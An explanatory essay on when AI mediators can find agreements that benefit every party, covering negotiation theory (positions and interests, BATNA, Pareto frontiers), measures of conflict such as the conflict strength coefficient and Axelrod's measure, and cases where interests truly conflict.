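# When AI mediators can find agreements that benefit every party, and when interests truly conflict

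## Joint gains, conflicts of interest and the mediator's job

An AI mediator helps parties reach an agreement without taking a side or imposing an outcome. The parties may be a buyer and a seller, a couple dividing their property, or the residents of a town who want a statement they can all sign. Interest in such systems comes partly from the practice of settling disputes and partly from research on pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI to serve people whose values differ without reducing them to one set of values. Mediation is one natural way to do this because people can accept the same terms while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

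Much of the hope for AI mediators rests on the observation that people often fight when an arrangement exists that all of them would prefer, which popular books call a "win-win". In other quarrels, one party can gain only if another loses. Many quarrels involve both possible joint gains and real conflicts of interest.

### The orange and the window

The standard example in negotiation courses is a dispute between two sisters over an orange. They settle by cutting it in half, but one wanted only the juice and the other only the peel, so each could have had all of what she needed. Rowe (2004), in *Notes on Negotiations 101*, a set of teaching notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the story to separate positions from interests. A position is what a party demands, here the orange. An interest is the reason for the demand, such as a cake that needs flavoring or a cold that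 calls for juice. A third party who asked each sister why she wanted the orange would find the better solution.

Writers often credit the orange story to Mary Parker Follett, an American theorist of politics and management in the early twentieth century. *Integrative Negotiation* (Chang, Hwang and Krasa, 2024) places it in a lecture she gave in 1925. The attribution is doubtful. *Constructive Conflict* (Follett, 1925) uses the example of a window in a Harvard library. Another reader wanted it open and Follett wanted it shut, so they opened a window in the next room, which gave him more air and kept the north wind off her. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *To Mary Parker Follett an apology from a fan* (2021) treats the window and the orange as separate stories and finds the window story much more believable.

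Follett used the case to distinguish what she called integration from two other ways of ending a conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives something up, and she expected the quarrel to return because neither would be content with part of what it wanted. In integration, both sides get what they want and neither sacrifices anything. Her solution depended on luck, because nobody was sitting in the next room. A reader there would have had to sit in a draft without having any say in the agreement.

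Mary Parker Follett did not think integration was always possible. Cohen (2020), in *A Labor Theory of Negotiation*, quotes her counterexamples: two men who want to marry the same woman, and two sons who both want the old family home. When Rowe asks her students how common the orange solution is in real life, they shake their heads and mention scarce resources, time and space.

### Fallbacks, zones and frontiers

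A party's fallback is what it gets if there is no agreement, which the negotiation literature calls its BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Suppose a car dealer has offered the owner of a used car $8,000, and a private buyer could get an equivalent car elsewhere for $10,000. The owner should refuse anything below $8,000, and the buyer should refuse to pay more than $10,000. The prices between those figures form the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to its fallback. If the dealer had offered $11,000, the zone would be empty, and a mediator who talked the pair into a sale would harm at least one of them.

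A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The sisters make one if they stop splitting the orange in half and instead give one sister all the peel and the other all the juice. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no party can gain unless another loses. In the orange story, the frontier is a single point because both sisters can have everything they want. In the car sale, every price from $8,000 to $10,000 lies on the frontier, and raising the price from $8,500 to $9,000 moves $500 from the buyer to the owner.

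People easily confuse a larger total with a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one party better off and none worse off. *Bargaining and Compromise* (Luban 1985), a philosopher's review of the negotiation literature, gives an example. Under one arrangement, A gets 2 and B gets −2. Under another, each gets 1. Switching from the first to the second raises the total from 0 to 2, but A loses 1 and has no evident motive to agree. If the payoffs are in money, B can make the switch worthwhile for A by paying A a little more than 1 out of B's gain of 3. If they are not, or if B will not pay, the switch leaves A worse off.

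### What "win-win" runs together

With these terms it is possible to pull apart three questions that the phrase "win-win" merges:

- Is there any deal that all parties prefer to no deal?
- Is there a deal that all parties prefer to the one on the table?
- Once no such deal is left, who gets what?

A single negotiation can involve both joint gains and a conflict of interest. In the car sale, many prices are better for both sides than no deal. But if they are negotiating only over price, no price is better for both than another, and they are competing over $2,000. A mediator could accurately tell them that both gain from a sale, but it would be misleading to say that both gain from a sale at $9,900 instead of $9,000.

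Even people who agree that a gain exists can disagree about how to share it. In an example from Rhodes House's *Split the Pie*, Anju would earn $50 in interest on her own and Bharat $400, while together they would earn $750, so cooperation adds $300. *Split the Pie* proposes dividing that $300 equally, because both people are equally necessary to it, which leaves Anju with $200 and Bharat with $550. Bharat might prefer to divide the full $750 in proportion to what each would have earned alone, which would give Anju about $83 and him about $667. Both divisions leave each person better off than acting alone, so choosing between them requires a principle of fairness or depends on bargaining strength.

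The standard terms for this split come from Richard Walton and Robert McKersie's *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965). Walsh's *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years* summarizes distributive bargaining as covering situations in which one side's gain is necessarily the other's loss. Integrative bargaining looks for ideas that let both sides do better. Walton and McKersie also distinguished two kinds of agenda item. An "issue" has a fixed total value to divide, while the total value of a "problem" depends on the solution. They studied unions and employers and held that wage setting involved pure conflicts of interest.

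Walton and McKersie defined an integrative outcome more loosely than a Pareto improvement. Cohen reports that they included arrangements every party prefers to the status quo, but also those that improve on the status quo while requiring no more than a "token sacrifice" from someone. Someone then has to judge that one side's loss is small compared with the other's gain. Walton and McKersie accepted that such comparisons between people are hard, but thought them unavoidable in practice. A mediator using this looser definition may call a deal integrative even though one party, by its own reckoning, would rather have kept what it had.

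Cohen also argues that the idea changed between Follett and modern textbooks. Follett expected people to revise what they valued as they worked together, and wanted managers and workers to arrive at common ends. Later theorists took each party's preferences as given and looked for trades that satisfied them better. The modern version is easier to measure, and it underlies tools such as the conflict strength coefficient, which measures how opposed two parties' interests are. But it leaves out parties whose wants change during the conversation, which mediators do see. Whether an agreement makes such a party better off may depend on whether one asks them before or after the change.

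The labels "integrative" and "distributive" fit whole negotiations badly. Indisputably's *Symposium Book Club* summarizes an objection by James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar, that no subject is distributive by nature. Even money can be part of a joint gain once the parties link it to something else. The owner of the car might accept a lower price in exchange for keeping it another month, if the buyer is in no hurry. Sebenius also objected to treating the two kinds of bargaining as separate activities, because how the parties discover a gain affects how they divide it.

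Chang and colleagues model one version of that link mathematically. Two parties start from a known arrangement, such as the halved orange, and can spend time and money learning whether an untried alternative would be better. If they adopt the alternative, each receives its payoff under the old arrangement plus a share of the surplus set by its bargaining power. A party that expects a tenth of a $100 gain will not spend $15 looking for it. Increasing one party's share can therefore discourage the other from searching, and past some point the first party can lose more from this than it gains from the larger share. An AI mediator that reduced the time and money needed to search would plausibly make both parties more willing to do it. They would still have to fight over the surplus or agree on a rule for dividing it.

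### Better off than what?

The claim that an agreement benefits every party is incomplete without a baseline. At least three are in common use: what each party would get with no agreement, what it gets under its existing agreement, and what it is entitled to. These can differ widely, as they can in a dispute over a rental deposit.

A landlord has kept a tenant's $3,000 deposit. The tenant has an 80 percent chance of winning all of it back in court, so her expected award is $2,400. Suing would cost her $1,500 in fees and lost wages, so she would expect to net $900. The landlord would expect to pay $3,000, which is the $2,400 award plus $600 in costs. They have provisionally agreed on $1,500. The landlord now wants to renegotiate, and a mediator suggests $1,200.

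| Baseline | Tenant, if paid $1,200 | Landlord, if he pays $1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement (they go to court) | gains $300 | gains $1,800 |
| Current agreement ($1,500) | loses $300 | gains $300 |
| Expected court award ($2,400) | loses $1,200 | gains $1,200 |

The same $1,200 benefits both parties on the first line but is a transfer from tenant to landlord on the other two. Which line is relevant depends partly on facts the mediator can check. If the provisional settlement binds the landlord, the tenant can refuse to reopen it and keep her $1,500. If he is free to withdraw, her real alternative is court. Leaving the payment at $1,500 and adding a letter of reference, worth $200 to the tenant and costing the landlord nothing, would be a Pareto improvement on the current agreement, but would still leave her $700 short of the expected award.

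The tenant's fallback is her expected award minus the cost of enforcing her claim. If courts made the losing side pay the winner's costs, her fallback would be higher and the landlord's position weaker, though he would owe her the same amount. Luban lists several possible tests of a successful settlement, including whether it matches the "shadow verdict", the outcome a fair court would reach, less the costs of litigation. If the tenant's expected award is used as that outcome, subtracting her costs gives $900 again. A mediator that uses this figure as a measure of fairness will settle poor claimants' cases for less than rich claimants', because the rich can more easily afford the same legal bill and their threat to sue is more credible. The expected award is also an imperfect measure of what a tenant is owed. A tenant who left the flat spotless could say that she is owed $3,000, whatever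 the odds in court.

In Luban's simpler example, Rich and Poor can have $1,000 if they agree how to divide it. Rich offers $100 and threatens to walk away. Rich can afford to lose the money and Poor cannot, so Poor accepts. Both are better off than with no agreement, but Luban expects most people to find the result outrageous. Each was equally necessary to the $1,000, just as Anju and Bharat were equally necessary to their $300, but this did not help Poor get more. The argument that an equal split is fair therefore does not predict what a party who badly needs the money will settle for.

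He also complains that social scientists often count a negotiation as successful if it ends in agreement, however lopsided. The Rich and Poor negotiation would be a complete success by that measure. Anyone who builds or buys an AI mediator faces the same temptation, since settlement rates are easier to collect than information about what each party is entitled to.

### The mediator's job

Mediators carry information between parties who do not trust each other enough to share it directly. They calm people down, or at least keep them talking. Some also propose terms and draft the text that the parties will sign.

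Passing information between the parties resolves the dispute over the orange. It can also reveal a zone of possible agreement that neither side can see. If the owner of the car tells the mediator in confidence that she would take $8,000, and the buyer admits that he would pay $10,000, the mediator can tell them that a sale makes sense without disclosing either number. But both have a reason to misstate their limits, because a mediator who believes the owner's minimum is $9,500 will probably suggest a higher price.

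Arbitrators hear the parties and then decide the dispute, usually after the parties have promised to obey the decision, whereas anyone in a mediation can refuse the terms and take the fallback. An adviser to one side owes loyalty to that side and should sometimes recommend against settling. An AI that negotiates for one party does more than advise, since it makes offers on that party's behalf and tries to capture as much of the surplus as it can. One language model could fill any of these roles, which differ in whose instructions it follows, whose secrets it holds, and whether the people who receive its proposal or decision can refuse it.

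The right to refuse protects each party only from deals worse than its fallback. The tenant can reject $800, but she has reason to accept $1,200 if court is her only alternative. A mediator that proposes a figure therefore affects how the gains are divided, even if it doesn't mean to favor anyone. In the car sale, suggesting $9,000 gives each side half of the $2,000, while suggesting $8,400 gives the buyer $1,600 of it. The buyer and seller are free to refuse either price, but both are better off with either one than with no deal. A mediator that only carries messages can leave the choice of figure to the parties, but one that drafts terms has to propose a figure itself.

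## Where joint gains come from and how they are measured

A mediator looking for joint gains will often find differences between the parties more useful than common ground. Gilson and Mnookin (1995), in *Business Lawyers and Value Creation for Clients*, observe that students in negotiation courses often get this wrong. Their example is a vegetarian who owns a chicken and a meat eater who owns a large vegetable garden. The two can make a good trade because they like different foods.

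### Differences, shared wants and new options

Parties that value issues differently can trade concessions across them, which is called logrolling. Lax and Sebenius, in an article drawn from their 2006 book *3-D Negotiation*, describe how Egypt and Israel negotiated over the Sinai. The borders they proposed were incompatible, but Israel cared more about security and Egypt more about sovereignty, so they agreed on a demilitarized zone under the Egyptian flag. To make this trade, the negotiators had to split the border dispute into two issues, who would own the land and whose army could be stationed there.

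Joint gains can also come from disagreement about the future. Lax and Sebenius imagine an entrepreneur selling her company to a buyer who doubts that it will grow. Suppose she wants at least $8 million and he will pay at most $6.5 million, so no fixed price works. He could pay $5 million now and another $5 million if the company meets a sales target. She thinks the chance of that is 80 percent and values the offer at $9 million. He thinks it is 20 percent and expects to pay $6 million. Both gain by their own estimates, but the estimates cannot both be right. Once the sales figures are in, the second $5 million is a pure transfer. If the buyer controls the company in the meantime, the seller also needs some way to monitor him.

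Differences in attitudes to risk and delay can also create joint gains. A farmer who could not survive a bad year may sell the crop before the harvest to a merchant who buys from hundreds of farms and can absorb a loss. The price is fixed slightly below what the crop will probably fetch. An heir with debts may take most of the cash this year while her brother waits five years for a larger sum. Each trade can leave both parties better off than no deal would. But people are often impatient or cautious because they are poor, and a mediator who treats the heir's hurry as a mere preference may overlook how much money she gives up to be paid early.

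Some gains require no trade. On a compatible issue, the parties want the same outcome, whether or not they know it. Gilson and Mnookin give the example of divorcing parents, who both benefit if their child is happy and does well at school. They also list economies of scale as a source of gain. For example, two farms that each need a harvester for a week can share one.

New options can help when no trade among the existing ones would. Pruitt (1983), in *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, calls a new option "bridging" if it meets the most important interests behind both sides' demands, although neither side gets what it first asked for. Follett's open window in the next room is an example. In "cost cutting", one side gets its way and the other is harmed less by it. A bakery might keep its night deliveries but switch to quieter trucks. If quieter trucks were unavailable, the bakery could pay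 the neighbor for the lost sleep, which Pruitt would call nonspecific compensation because the payment is unrelated to the noise. Bridging and cost cutting usually require knowing something about why the parties want what they demand. Pruitt also thought that integrative agreements usually need a third party, although Follett and the other reader reached theirs without one.

Finally, people may agree on a trade but not make it because they do not trust each other to carry it out. A homeowner will not pay a builder in advance, and the builder will not work for months on a promise of later payment. If the homeowner deposits the money with an escrow agent, who releases it as the builder finishes each stage, both can go ahead. Gilson and Mnookin count such arrangements as a separate source of gain. They also warn that negotiating can take enough time and money to use up the surplus it was supposed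 to create.

### Iron, coal and sulfur

In 1975, the psychologists Dean Pruitt and Steven Lewis published a laboratory task that lets researchers calculate the gain from logrolling exactly. *Conflict Strength* (Majer, Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2022) uses it to show how issues that allow such trades differ from issues that do not. A buyer and a seller have to agree on prices for iron, coal and sulfur, each chosen from nine options labeled A to I. For each material, the buyer's profit falls in equal steps from its maximum at A to zero at I, and the seller's rises in equal steps from zero at A to its maximum at I.

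| Material | Buyer's profit at price A | Seller's profit at price I |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | $2,000 | $800 |
| Coal | $800 | $2,000 |
| Sulfur | $1,200 | $1,200 |

The buyer and seller want opposite prices on all three materials. If they choose the middle price, E, for each, the buyer makes $1,000 on iron, $400 on coal and $600 on sulfur, while the seller makes $400, $1,000 and $600. Each side makes $2,000 in total, which looks fair and sensible to someone who can see only one side's profits.

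They can do better because iron matters more to the buyer and coal matters more to the seller. Moving the iron price one step toward A gives the buyer $250 and costs the seller $100. Moving the coal price one step toward I does the reverse. Making both moves leaves each side $150 better off. Four such exchanges take iron to A and coal to I, which raises each side's profit by $600, to $2,600.

The parties can't make such a trade on sulfur because it matters equally to both. Each step in its price moves $150 from one side to the other, and the total stays at $1,200. After the parties have traded iron for coal, the buyer can make more on sulfur only by taking the same amount from the seller. Asking for some of the coal concession back would cost the seller $250 for every $100 the buyer gained.

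The sulfur price therefore determines who gets the benefit of the trade. At price E, the buyer and seller share it equally. At price A, the buyer makes $3,200 and the seller makes $2,000, which is what the seller would have made if they had split everything evenly. That deal is still a Pareto improvement on the even split, and so is the reverse, in which the seller makes $3,200 and the buyer $2,000. A mediator could propose any of the nine sulfur prices and correctly say that neither side does worse than under the even split, even though the choice shifts up to $1,200 from one side to the other.

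### The conflict strength coefficient

Integrative potential is how much better all parties could do than by splitting every issue down the middle. Researchers have been trying to measure it for decades. Tutzauer (1990), in *Integrative Potential and Information Exchange as Antecedents of Joint Benefit*, introduced one measure and tried it out on a variant of Pruitt's bargaining scenario. Majer and colleagues wanted a number that would make different laboratory tasks comparable, because researchers usually just label a task "integrative" or "distributive". Their conflict strength coefficient is:

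**conflict strength = 1 − (joint optimum − compromise) ÷ (individual optimum − compromise)**

The coefficient is calculated from three possible profits for one negotiator. In this example, the negotiator earns $2,000 from the compromise, which is the middle option on every issue. The joint optimum, $2,600, is the negotiator's profit when the two sides cooperate as well as possible. The individual optimum, $4,000, is the profit from winning every issue. The joint optimum is $600 above the compromise and the individual optimum is $2,000 above it, so the coefficient is 1 − 600/2,000, or 0.70.

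In this task, a negotiator can gain $600 over the compromise by cooperating and $2,000 by winning everything. The cooperative gain is 30 percent of the competitive one, so the coefficient is 0.70. The coefficient is 1 when the parties disagree only about a price, as in the car sale, because cooperation adds nothing to the compromise. It is 0 when both can have everything they want, as the two sisters could with the orange. Majer and colleagues describe anything above 0.66 as high conflict strength, so the iron, coal and sulfur task counts as high even though logrolling raises both sides' profits by 30 percent. The 68 laboratory tasks they surveyed also average 0.70.

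Their verbal explanation of the coefficient is wrong. They say that a value of 0.65 means the competitive incentives are "65% larger" than the cooperative ones, and the accompanying website, *Conflict Strength Coefficient*, gives the same interpretation. The formula actually shows how much *smaller* the cooperative gain is. If the coefficient is 0.70 and the cooperative gain is $600, the competitive gain is $2,000. The cooperative gain is 70 percent smaller than the competitive gain, but the competitive gain is 233 percent larger than the cooperative one. Their explanation would put the competitive gain at only $1,020. The mistake is most obvious at a coefficient of 1, where the cooperative gain is zero and no positive competitive gain can be 100 percent larger than it.

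A second task in the paper shows that the same coefficient can also describe quite different situations. In a 1999 experiment by Keith Murnighan and colleagues, a city planner and a developer negotiate over six issues. They want the same thing on two of them, retail space and the choice of inspector. Their interests are directly opposed and equally strong on two others, open space and building height. They can trade the remaining two, financing and subcontractors. The researchers made two versions that differ only in the points attached to the issues, and the coefficient is 0.28 in one and 0.65 in the other.

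In the 0.28 version, each side can gain 3,300 points over the compromise, of which 1,800 come from trading financing for subcontractors and 1,500 from the two compatible issues. In the 0.65 version, each side can gain 1,600 points, of which only 100 come from the trade and 1,500 again come from the compatible issues. A mediator could therefore achieve almost all of this smaller gain by getting both sides to say how much retail space they want and which inspector they prefer. Once they had settled those two issues, the coefficient for the remaining four would be 0.97.

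Majer and colleagues measure compatible issues from the middle option because participants in these experiments see only their own payoffs, so they do not know at the outset that they agree. In a real dispute, the parties may have known for months that they agree on an issue. Counting that agreement as a gain from mediation would then exaggerate what a mediator could add.

The coefficient applies only to two parties with symmetric payoffs, where one side's stakes mirror the other's, as the buyer's interest in iron mirrors the seller's interest in coal. Majer and colleagues suggest combining several coefficients for other cases, but a combined figure could conceal that one party has much to gain from cooperating and another has almost nothing. The formula also requires a number for how much each party values each option. Experimenters assign these numbers themselves, but a divorce mediator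 would have to estimate them from what two angry spouses say.

The formula also leaves out fallbacks. Suppose the buyer and the seller of iron, coal and sulfur each had another offer worth $2,700. The most they can make together is $5,200, so no deal between them could beat both offers, yet the coefficient would still be 0.70. The coefficient also covers only the options listed. If the only options for Follett's window were degrees of open and shut, the coefficient would be 1. A mediator who took this as proof that no joint gain was possible would miss the option of opening a window in the next room.

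Across the tasks for which Majer and colleagues could find results, negotiators tended to achieve a smaller share of the available joint gain when the coefficient was higher. The correlation was moderate (−0.42), and they caution that the tasks differed in other ways that could have affected it.

### Axelrod's measure

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, proposed a measure in *Conflict of Interest* (1970) that takes fallbacks into account. Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, sets it out in detail. The measure uses a graph with one party's payoff on each axis. One point on the graph shows the payoffs if there is no agreement, and another combines the best payoff each party could hope for. These two points are opposite corners of a rectangle. Axelrod's measure is the share of the rectangle that the parties cannot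 reach by any agreement.

For the car sale, the rectangle is a square because the owner and the buyer could each hope for the whole $2,000 surplus. They can reach only combinations totaling $2,000 or less, which fill half the square, so the measure is 0.5. A dispute purely over price therefore scores 0.5 on Axelrod's measure and 1 on Majer and colleagues' measure. For iron, coal and sulfur, Axelrod's measure is about 0.31 if neither side gets anything without a deal and prices can vary continuously.

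Suppose the buyer and the seller could each make $2,000 elsewhere. Neither would accept less, so the only efficient deals left are ones where they trade iron for coal and then argue about sulfur. They are dividing $1,200, and Axelrod's measure rises to 0.5. The conflict strength coefficient stays at 0.70 because the payoff tables have not changed. A mediator who wants to know what the parties still have to fight over would learn more from Axelrod's measure.

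Hausken disputes the idea that better fallbacks mean more conflict. If failing to agree would be very bad for both sides, each has reason to expect the other to give in, and may therefore insist harder on its own terms. Worse fallbacks should then produce more conflict, yet they lower Axelrod's measure. Hausken also objects to including outcomes that the parties have no realistic chance of reaching. In one of his examples, the parties can agree on payoffs of 4 and 3 or of 3 and 4, and get 1 and 2 if they fail to agree. Axelrod's measure is then 1/6. Adding one outcome that gives the first party 6 and another that gives the second party 5 raises it to 2/3, even though each of these outcomes gives the other party no more than it would get without an agreement.

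Part of this disagreement is about what the word "conflict" should mean. Axelrod was measuring how far interests diverge, and Hausken wanted to explain how often people fight. But Axelrod expected the two to go together, and Malouf and Roth (1981) tested this experimentally in *Disagreement in Bargaining*. They found that Axelrod's measure predicted how long people took to reach agreement well, but how often they failed to reach one poorly. It is therefore risky to use a measure of opposed interests to forecast whether mediation will succeed.

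### Measuring priorities alone

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) uses a simpler measure. Participants in a simulated dispute over a basketball jersey distributed 100 points among the issues according to how much each mattered to them. Integrative potential is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two parties' lists of points. Cosine similarity is calculated by multiplying the parties' points on each issue, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. Integrative potential is therefore 0 if the parties have identical priorities and 1 if no issue matters to both. A high score indicates a large potential gain, unlike a high score on the other two measures, which indicates conflict.

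In the iron, coal and sulfur task, the buyer's priorities are 50, 20 and 30 points and the seller's are 20, 50 and 30. Multiplying the two priorities for each material and adding the results gives 2,900. Dividing that by 3,800, the product of the lengths of the two priority vectors, gives a similarity of 0.76. The integrative potential is one minus the similarity, or 0.24.

This shortcut is reasonable if the parties want opposite things on every issue, because trades then depend on differences in their priorities. The priorities alone determine the conflict strength coefficient for such a task. Turning the buyer's priorities into the seller's would mean moving 30 of the 100 points from iron to coal, and the cooperative gain is likewise 30 percent of the competitive one. The cosine measure gives a slightly different number but depends on the same differences. It also works when the parties'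 priorities do not mirror each other, which is useful when participants choose their own.

But the cosine measure includes only priorities, not whether one side's gain on an issue means a loss for the other. Suppose the seller wanted the same sulfur price as the buyer. Both could then make the full $1,200 on sulfur, and cooperating would bring each side $3,200 instead of $2,600. Each side's gain over the compromise would double from $600 to $1,200. The cosine measure would stay at 0.24 because the points would not change.

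| Case | Conflict strength | Axelrod's measure | 1 − cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car sale, price only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Iron, coal and sulfur | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Same task, but both want the same sulfur price | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

(The figures for Axelrod's measure in the last two rows assume that neither side gets anything without a deal.)

The jersey dispute contains an issue of this kind. The buyer and the seller have opposed interests in the refund and in whether each negative review stays up. But each also assigns points to receiving a formal apology, so if they apologize to each other, both get their full points for that issue. Hale and Gratch's measure does not count this gain. If an apology were the only thing either of them wanted, the integrative potential would be zero by that measure, even though two apologies would settle the dispute.

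## When no agreement can make every party better off

Sometimes, however well a mediator searches, every possible deal leaves at least one party no better off than it would be without a deal. More often, many deals would benefit both parties, but they fight over which one to choose because none is better for everyone than the rest. Five conditions produce one or the other of these situations. Payments, additional issues, turn-taking or separate rules can sometimes resolve the conflict, so a mediator has to know when they fail.

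### An empty zone

In the car sale, there would be no zone of possible agreement if a dealer offered the owner $11,000 and the buyer could get a comparable car elsewhere for $10,000. A side payment can't create one, because the price is already a payment between them, but adding another issue to the negotiation might. Suppose the owner has winter tires and a roof box that fit only this model. She could sell them for $200, and he would have to spend $1,500 on new ones. She would accept $11,200 for everything and he would pay up to $11,500, so a deal is possible. If new ones cost only $1,000, he would pay at most $11,000 and they should not make a deal, although people sometimes sign agreements even when no zone exists.

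An empty zone is unsurprising when the parties lose little by walking away, but harder to explain when the fallback is a fight that destroys part of what they are fighting over. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that under very broad conditions there are settlements that rational states would both prefer to a risky and costly war. The same reasoning applies to the tenant's deposit, where the $2,100 between the least she would accept and the most the landlord would pay equals what the two would together spend on going to court.

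Destructive fights happen anyway, partly because each side has private information and an incentive to misstate it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyzes another reason: both sides may see a deal they prefer to fighting but have no way to make each other keep it. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the value of a disputed territory, and one state is about to become stronger. Its rival could accept a good division today but expects the state to demand a new one once it is stronger. In Powell's model, a sufficiently patient rival attacks now if waiting would reduce its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, because that reduction, multiplied by the four-fifths of the value that survives a war, exceeds the fifth that the war destroys.

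An outside guarantor could solve this problem if both sides believed it would act, but better information might not solve it. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 after its leaders became more confident that they knew what Hitler wanted and that they would not grant it.

### A single divisible good

When the parties want more of the same thing and care about nothing else, no division of it can be changed to benefit one party without making another worse off. Land is the classic case. In *Shaping sustainable peace*, Sudulich, Morgan-Jones and colleagues (2026) examined how citizens weigh land against other parts of a peace settlement. In 2019 they surveyed 817 Greek Cypriots and 804 Turkish Cypriots, showing each person five pairs of possible settlements for Cyprus and asking them to choose one from each pair. The settlements differed in their terms on territory, government, compensation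 and security. If a term made no difference, people would choose settlements containing it half the time.

Turkish Cypriots chose 58 percent of the packages that left the Morphou area under their control, and Greek Cypriots chose 38 percent. No other term divided the communities as much. Both liked generous compensation for lost property. Greek Cypriots chose 58 percent of the packages that offered the most compensation, and Turkish Cypriots chose 54 percent.

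Compensation can therefore make a loss of land easier to accept. Loizides, Psaltis and colleagues (2022), in *Citizens and peace mediations in divided societies*, found a zone of possible agreement between the two publics when they tested complete settlements. Money from an outside donor can turn a dispute over land into a deal that both communities prefer to the status quo. But if one community has to pay the other, the money becomes a second divisible good to fight over, and the payment helps only if one side values the land more than the other does. Sudulich and colleagues leave open how much support compensation would keep in that case.

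Their results also suggest that a mediator should not rely on the form of an issue to predict whether people will divide over it. The researchers had expected power-sharing to split majorities from minorities, because guaranteeing power to one group takes some away from another. But in Cyprus the two communities' choices differed by less than five percentage points on every power-sharing option. In a second survey, of 738 people in Northern Ireland, the researchers expected everyone to like extra public spending. Nationalists favored a 10 percent increase, but Unionists preferred to match spending in the rest of the United Kingdom.

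### Identical priorities

Adding issues to a negotiation does not help if the parties want opposite things on all of them and weigh them identically. Suppose two nurses have to cover Christmas and New Year's Day, and only one can be off on each. Both value having Christmas off at 60 points and New Year's Day off at 40. If each gets one day off, they get 60 and 40 points. If one gets both days off, they get 100 and 0. The total is 100 either way, so no swap can make one nurse better off without making the other worse off.

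This assumes that half a day off is worth half as much as a whole one. If half a day is too short to visit family and is worth only a quarter of a whole day, splitting both days would give each nurse 25 points. Both would do better if each took one whole day. Identical priorities rule out joint gains only if the value of each issue rises in proportion to how much of it a party gets, and doesn't depend on how the other issues are settled.

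The nurses would still disagree about who gets Christmas. They could alternate, which would give each an average of 50 points a year, or they could add another issue to the negotiation, such as night shifts, which one of them may mind less. Alternating won't work if one of them is leaving in the spring, and adding issues won't help if they feel the same way about those too. Their similarity does make it easier to agree on what is fair, because neither has a special claim to Christmas and a coin toss treats them alike.

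### Indivisible goods

Two brothers both want the old family home, as in Follett's example. If one would give up his claim for $200,000 and the other would pay $300,000, a buyout at any price in between leaves both better off than a sale to strangers that neither wants. They could also take turns if it is a summer house. The case is hard when only one of them can live in the house and neither would give up his claim for any sum.

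Powell shows that even then there is a deal both prefer to a costly fight. Suppose the older brother would have a 60 percent chance of winning a lawsuit that used up a fifth of the house's value. On average he would get 48 percent of the value and his brother 32 percent. If they drew lots with the same odds, they would get 60 and 40 percent on average, because they would avoid the cost of the lawsuit. The brothers can sign a contract to respect the draw, and a court will enforce it. Powell compares this to binding arbitration and argues that states fight over indivisible goods because they have no such court.

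But the lottery benefits both brothers only before the draw, when each has a chance of getting the house. Afterward one has the house and the other has nothing, so a mediator would be wrong to call the outcome mutually beneficial.

Truly indivisible issues may also be rare. Powell quotes Fearon's view that states can usually reach a compromise by making side payments or linking the dispute to other matters. Powell also cites the political scientist Ron Hassner, who believes people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible. Many believers would presumably find a lottery over a holy site offensive even if the odds were good.

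### One rule for everyone

After Britain left the European Union, goods entering or leaving Northern Ireland had to go through customs somewhere. In the survey by Sudulich and colleagues, Unionists chose 58 percent of the packages that put the customs border between Northern Ireland and the Republic. Nationalists chose 63 percent of those that put it in the Irish Sea, between Northern Ireland and Great Britain. The two communities' choices differed by about 20 percentage points on each option.

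Separate rules can sometimes end this kind of dispute. The 1998 Belfast/Good Friday Agreement lets people in Northern Ireland hold both British and Irish citizenship, which works because one person's citizenship doesn't determine a neighbor's. Customs checks are different because a truck driving from Dublin to Belfast either has to stop at the border or doesn't. Sudulich and colleagues point out that a peace agreement can be deliberately vague about who controls an area, but someone must eventually decide which laws apply there.

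Separate rules also fail when people object to what others do. Someone who thinks caging hens is cruel will not be satisfied with the freedom to buy other eggs. Turn-taking is possible in principle, but it works badly for a customs border because businesses build warehouses and plan routes around the border. The remaining option is to compensate the people who dislike the rule, which works only if they think money can offset their objection.

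### Choosing a point on the frontier

Suppose a mediator has found every available joint gain, and the remaining options for two parties, A and B, lie on this frontier:

**B's payoff = 100 − (A's payoff)² ÷ 100**

A and B both get zero if they fail to agree. Raising A's payoff lowers B's only slightly at first, then by much more. Raising A's payoff from 10 to 20 lowers B's by 3 points, and raising it from 80 to 90 lowers B's by 17.

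A mediator who wanted the largest total would choose 50 for A and 75 for B. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that parties should maximize the product of their gains over their fallbacks, which gives A about 57.7 and B about 66.7. At that point, raising A's gain by 1 percent would lower B's by about 1 percent. A mediator who wanted equal gains would give each about 61.8. Compared with the split that has the largest total, the equal split gives A 11.8 more points and B 13.2 fewer.

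A fourth rule, named after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept. Here both could gain at most 100, so the rule gives the same result as equal gains. The two diverge if A gets a better fallback:

| Rule | Both fallbacks are 0 | A's fallback is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | A 50, B 75 | A 50, B 75 |
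| Nash | A 57.7, B 66.7 | A 72.6, B 47.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | A 61.8, B 61.8 | A 73.2, B 46.4 |
| Equal gains | A 61.8, B 61.8 | A 78.5, B 38.5 |

A mediator that recommends any of these points takes a position on fairness. Three of the four rules give A more because A has less to lose by walking away, as Rich did with Poor. Maximizing the total ignores A's new fallback and leaves A only 10 points better off than with no deal, while B gains 75. If A's fallback were 60, A would reject that proposal.

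The scale used to score each party's interests can also change which deal a rule selects. Suppose the mediator doubles every number on B's scale, perhaps because B describes the same stakes in stronger language. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still select the same deals, but maximizing the total now gives A only 25 points, while equalizing gains gives A 78. B would therefore have a reason to exaggerate its interest in the dispute if the mediator maximizes the total, and to understate it if the mediator equalizes gains.

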